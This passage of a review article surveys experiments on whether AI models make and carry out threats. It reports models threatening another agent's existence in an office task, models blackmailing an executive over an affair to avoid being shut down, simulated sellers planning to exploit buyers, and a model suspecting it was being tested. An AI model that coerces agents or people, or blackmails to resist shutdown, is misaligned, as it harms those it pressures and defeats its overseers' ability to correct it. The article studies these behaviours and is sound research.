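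The scenarios also included allies and rivals who were watching, and a warning that weakness would invite further challenges. But this audience existed only in the prompt, and no later opponent learned how a game had gone, so escalating to protect its reputation gained a model nothing beyond that game. Payne also ran every game in English, and *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) examines whether cultural associations in other languages can make models more restrained.

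### Managers whose subordinate says no

A 2026 experiment tested whether AI models make threats in an ordinary office setting. The model needed a simple piece of work, such as a tidied spreadsheet, from another AI agent called Atlas, which politely refused every time. The model could send Atlas another message, report that the task was finished or report that it had failed. Its instructions did not include applying pressure.

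The experimenters measured pressure on a nine-step scale. Step 1 was the original request, the lower steps included rephrasing the task, and steps 8 and 9 were threats to Atlas's standing or existence. They tested six models on ten tasks, three times each. At first, the models labelled their own messages on this scale.

The results differed sharply between developers. Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro threatened Atlas's existence in 89 of 120 conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 generally did no more than rephrase the task, and made one such threat in 60 conversations, in a later repeat of the experiment. These results are for an older generation of models, and the experimenters have since tested newer ones, including Claude Opus 5.

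Authority made threats more common. In the versions where the models couldn't see the scale and another model judged their messages, the four models from other developers threatened Atlas's existence in 45 per cent of conversations when the prompt described them as coordinating with a peer, and in 69 per cent when it described them as a manager. Adding an instruction not to coerce eliminated these threats. Giving Atlas a genuine scheduling conflict as an excuse had less effect. Grok and GPT-5.2 softened somewhat, while Gemini and DeepSeek still threatened every time.

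None of the models could carry out a threat, because none of their three options let them shut Atlas down. But the scenario said that Atlas would be decommissioned if it failed to deliver, so some of the messages may have been closer to what Schelling called a warning. And since Atlas always refused, the experiment couldn't show whether threats work. DeepSeek threatened to have Atlas shut down in nearly every conversation, but often returned to polite requests in longer ones. A bluffer might do the same, but DeepSeek had few alternatives because it had no way to punish Atlas.

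The artificial setting may have encouraged threats. In 10 of 30 conversations, DeepSeek wrote in its visible reasoning that it might be in a test, and it tended to make the most extreme threats in those conversations.

The pattern was nearly the opposite in a simulated trading firm, where the manager could do harm but rarely threatened to. In *Language–Action Decoupling*, Zhang, Febbo and Saini (2026) had one model, Llama 3.3 70B, play a founder, a manager and two traders. The manager reviewed the traders and divided 2 units of capital between them. Only 0.3 per cent of its 1,140 messages contained an explicit threat to take capital away. Yet when the founder's instructions attached consequences to poor performance, the average gap between the traders' shares rose from 0.55 to 0.85.

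Zhang and colleagues detected threats with a list of phrases that missed at least three threats of dismissal, so the true rate was probably somewhat higher. The change in the gap also depends heavily on one of the five levels of pressure they tested. Still, a count of threats would leave out most of what this manager did to its traders. The manager lost nothing by cutting a trader's capital, so it had no threat to carry out at a loss to itself.

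In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied agents of equal rank negotiating a meeting time. An agent told to use coercion got its preferred slot in 53.5 per cent of runs, but up to 44.7 per cent ended without a deal.

### The blackmail tests

The best-known threats by AI models came from tests that Aengus Lynch and colleagues published with Anthropic in June 2025. In the test described in Live Science's *Threaten an AI chatbot and it will lie, cheat*, the model controls a company email account and learns from the emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that day. Claude blackmailed him in 96 of 100 runs, for example by threatening to send details of the affair to "all relevant parties" if he went ahead. Fortune (2025) reports the same 96 per cent rate for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80 per cent for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and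 79 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

These rates show how often models made the threat. The tests didn't measure whether models would expose the executive if he refused. Later studies that reuse the scenario score it similarly. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) counts a response as blackmail if the model threatens to expose the affair or makes its silence conditional on not being replaced. Under the rules in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), telling other people about the affair without threatening the executive does not count as blackmail.

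A model facing deletion has no later targets to convince, so reputation gives it no reason to expose the executive. But it also has little to lose by doing so. It would have to send the emails before the shutdown or schedule them in advance. A version of the experiment in which the executive refuses and the model gets one more turn would be easy to run.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, doubt that Anthropic's training had rewarded such behaviour. They think safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted mostly of ordinary chats, so a model given an email account and a dilemma treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AIs do in fiction. In a related test of research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If they are right, the blackmail was partly an imitation of fiction,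 and the high rates are weak evidence of how a model would weigh the gains and losses from a threat.

More recent Claude models have largely stopped making these threats. The Jerusalem Post reports that they have had perfect scores on the evaluation since Claude Haiku 4.5. Training Sonnet 4 on examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar scenarios cut its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests only from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples that also explained the AI's ethical reasoning cut it to about 3 per cent. But a low score can be misleading. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone after training on scenarios like the test, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

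### Many targets, a visible record and a cost

To test whether an AI agent would punish one target to convince the rest, an experiment needs a series of targets who can see what happened to earlier ones, and an agent that loses something each time it carries out a threat. None of these experiments meets all of these requirements, though a few others meet some of them.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) gave AI sellers a public reputation in a simulated online market. When the experimenters probed the sellers' intentions, every seller planned to take advantage of buyers in the final period, when a good reputation would be worthless. The same reasoning applies to Selten's last target, although the sellers made no threats.

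In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), AI agents could pay to punish others in their group after seeing how much each had contributed to a shared fund. The option to punish raised final-round contributions by about 12 tokens when people played this game, but lowered them slightly among the AI agents. Being punished in one round hardly changed how likely an agent was to punish in the next, which suggests that the agents lack the anger that makes some human threats believable. However, they couldn't announce a punishment in advance, so this is evidence only about retaliation.

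*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) ran 320 games in which agents repeatedly chose whether to attack or do nothing. Each game ended at the first attack, so the agents could not learn from it.

| | Did agents make threats? | Could they inflict the harm? | Did inflicting it cost them anything? | Did later targets see the record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear crises | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it could also win territory | No, only the same opponent |
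| Office managers | Yes | No | – | No |
| Trading firm | Almost never | Yes | No | No, the same two traders throughout |
| Blackmail tests | Yes | The test stopped at the threat | – | No |
| Online market | No | Yes, by cheating buyers | Only a worse reputation | Yes |
| Shared fund | No | Yes | Yes | No, only the same group |

No published experiment seems to have put an AI agent in the position of the extortionist in the running example twenty times in a row. The nuclear crises come closest, but a model in them could gain territory by attacking, so it is impossible to tell an executed threat from an ordinary attempt to win. The extortionist in the running example would make no such gain by carrying out a threat.
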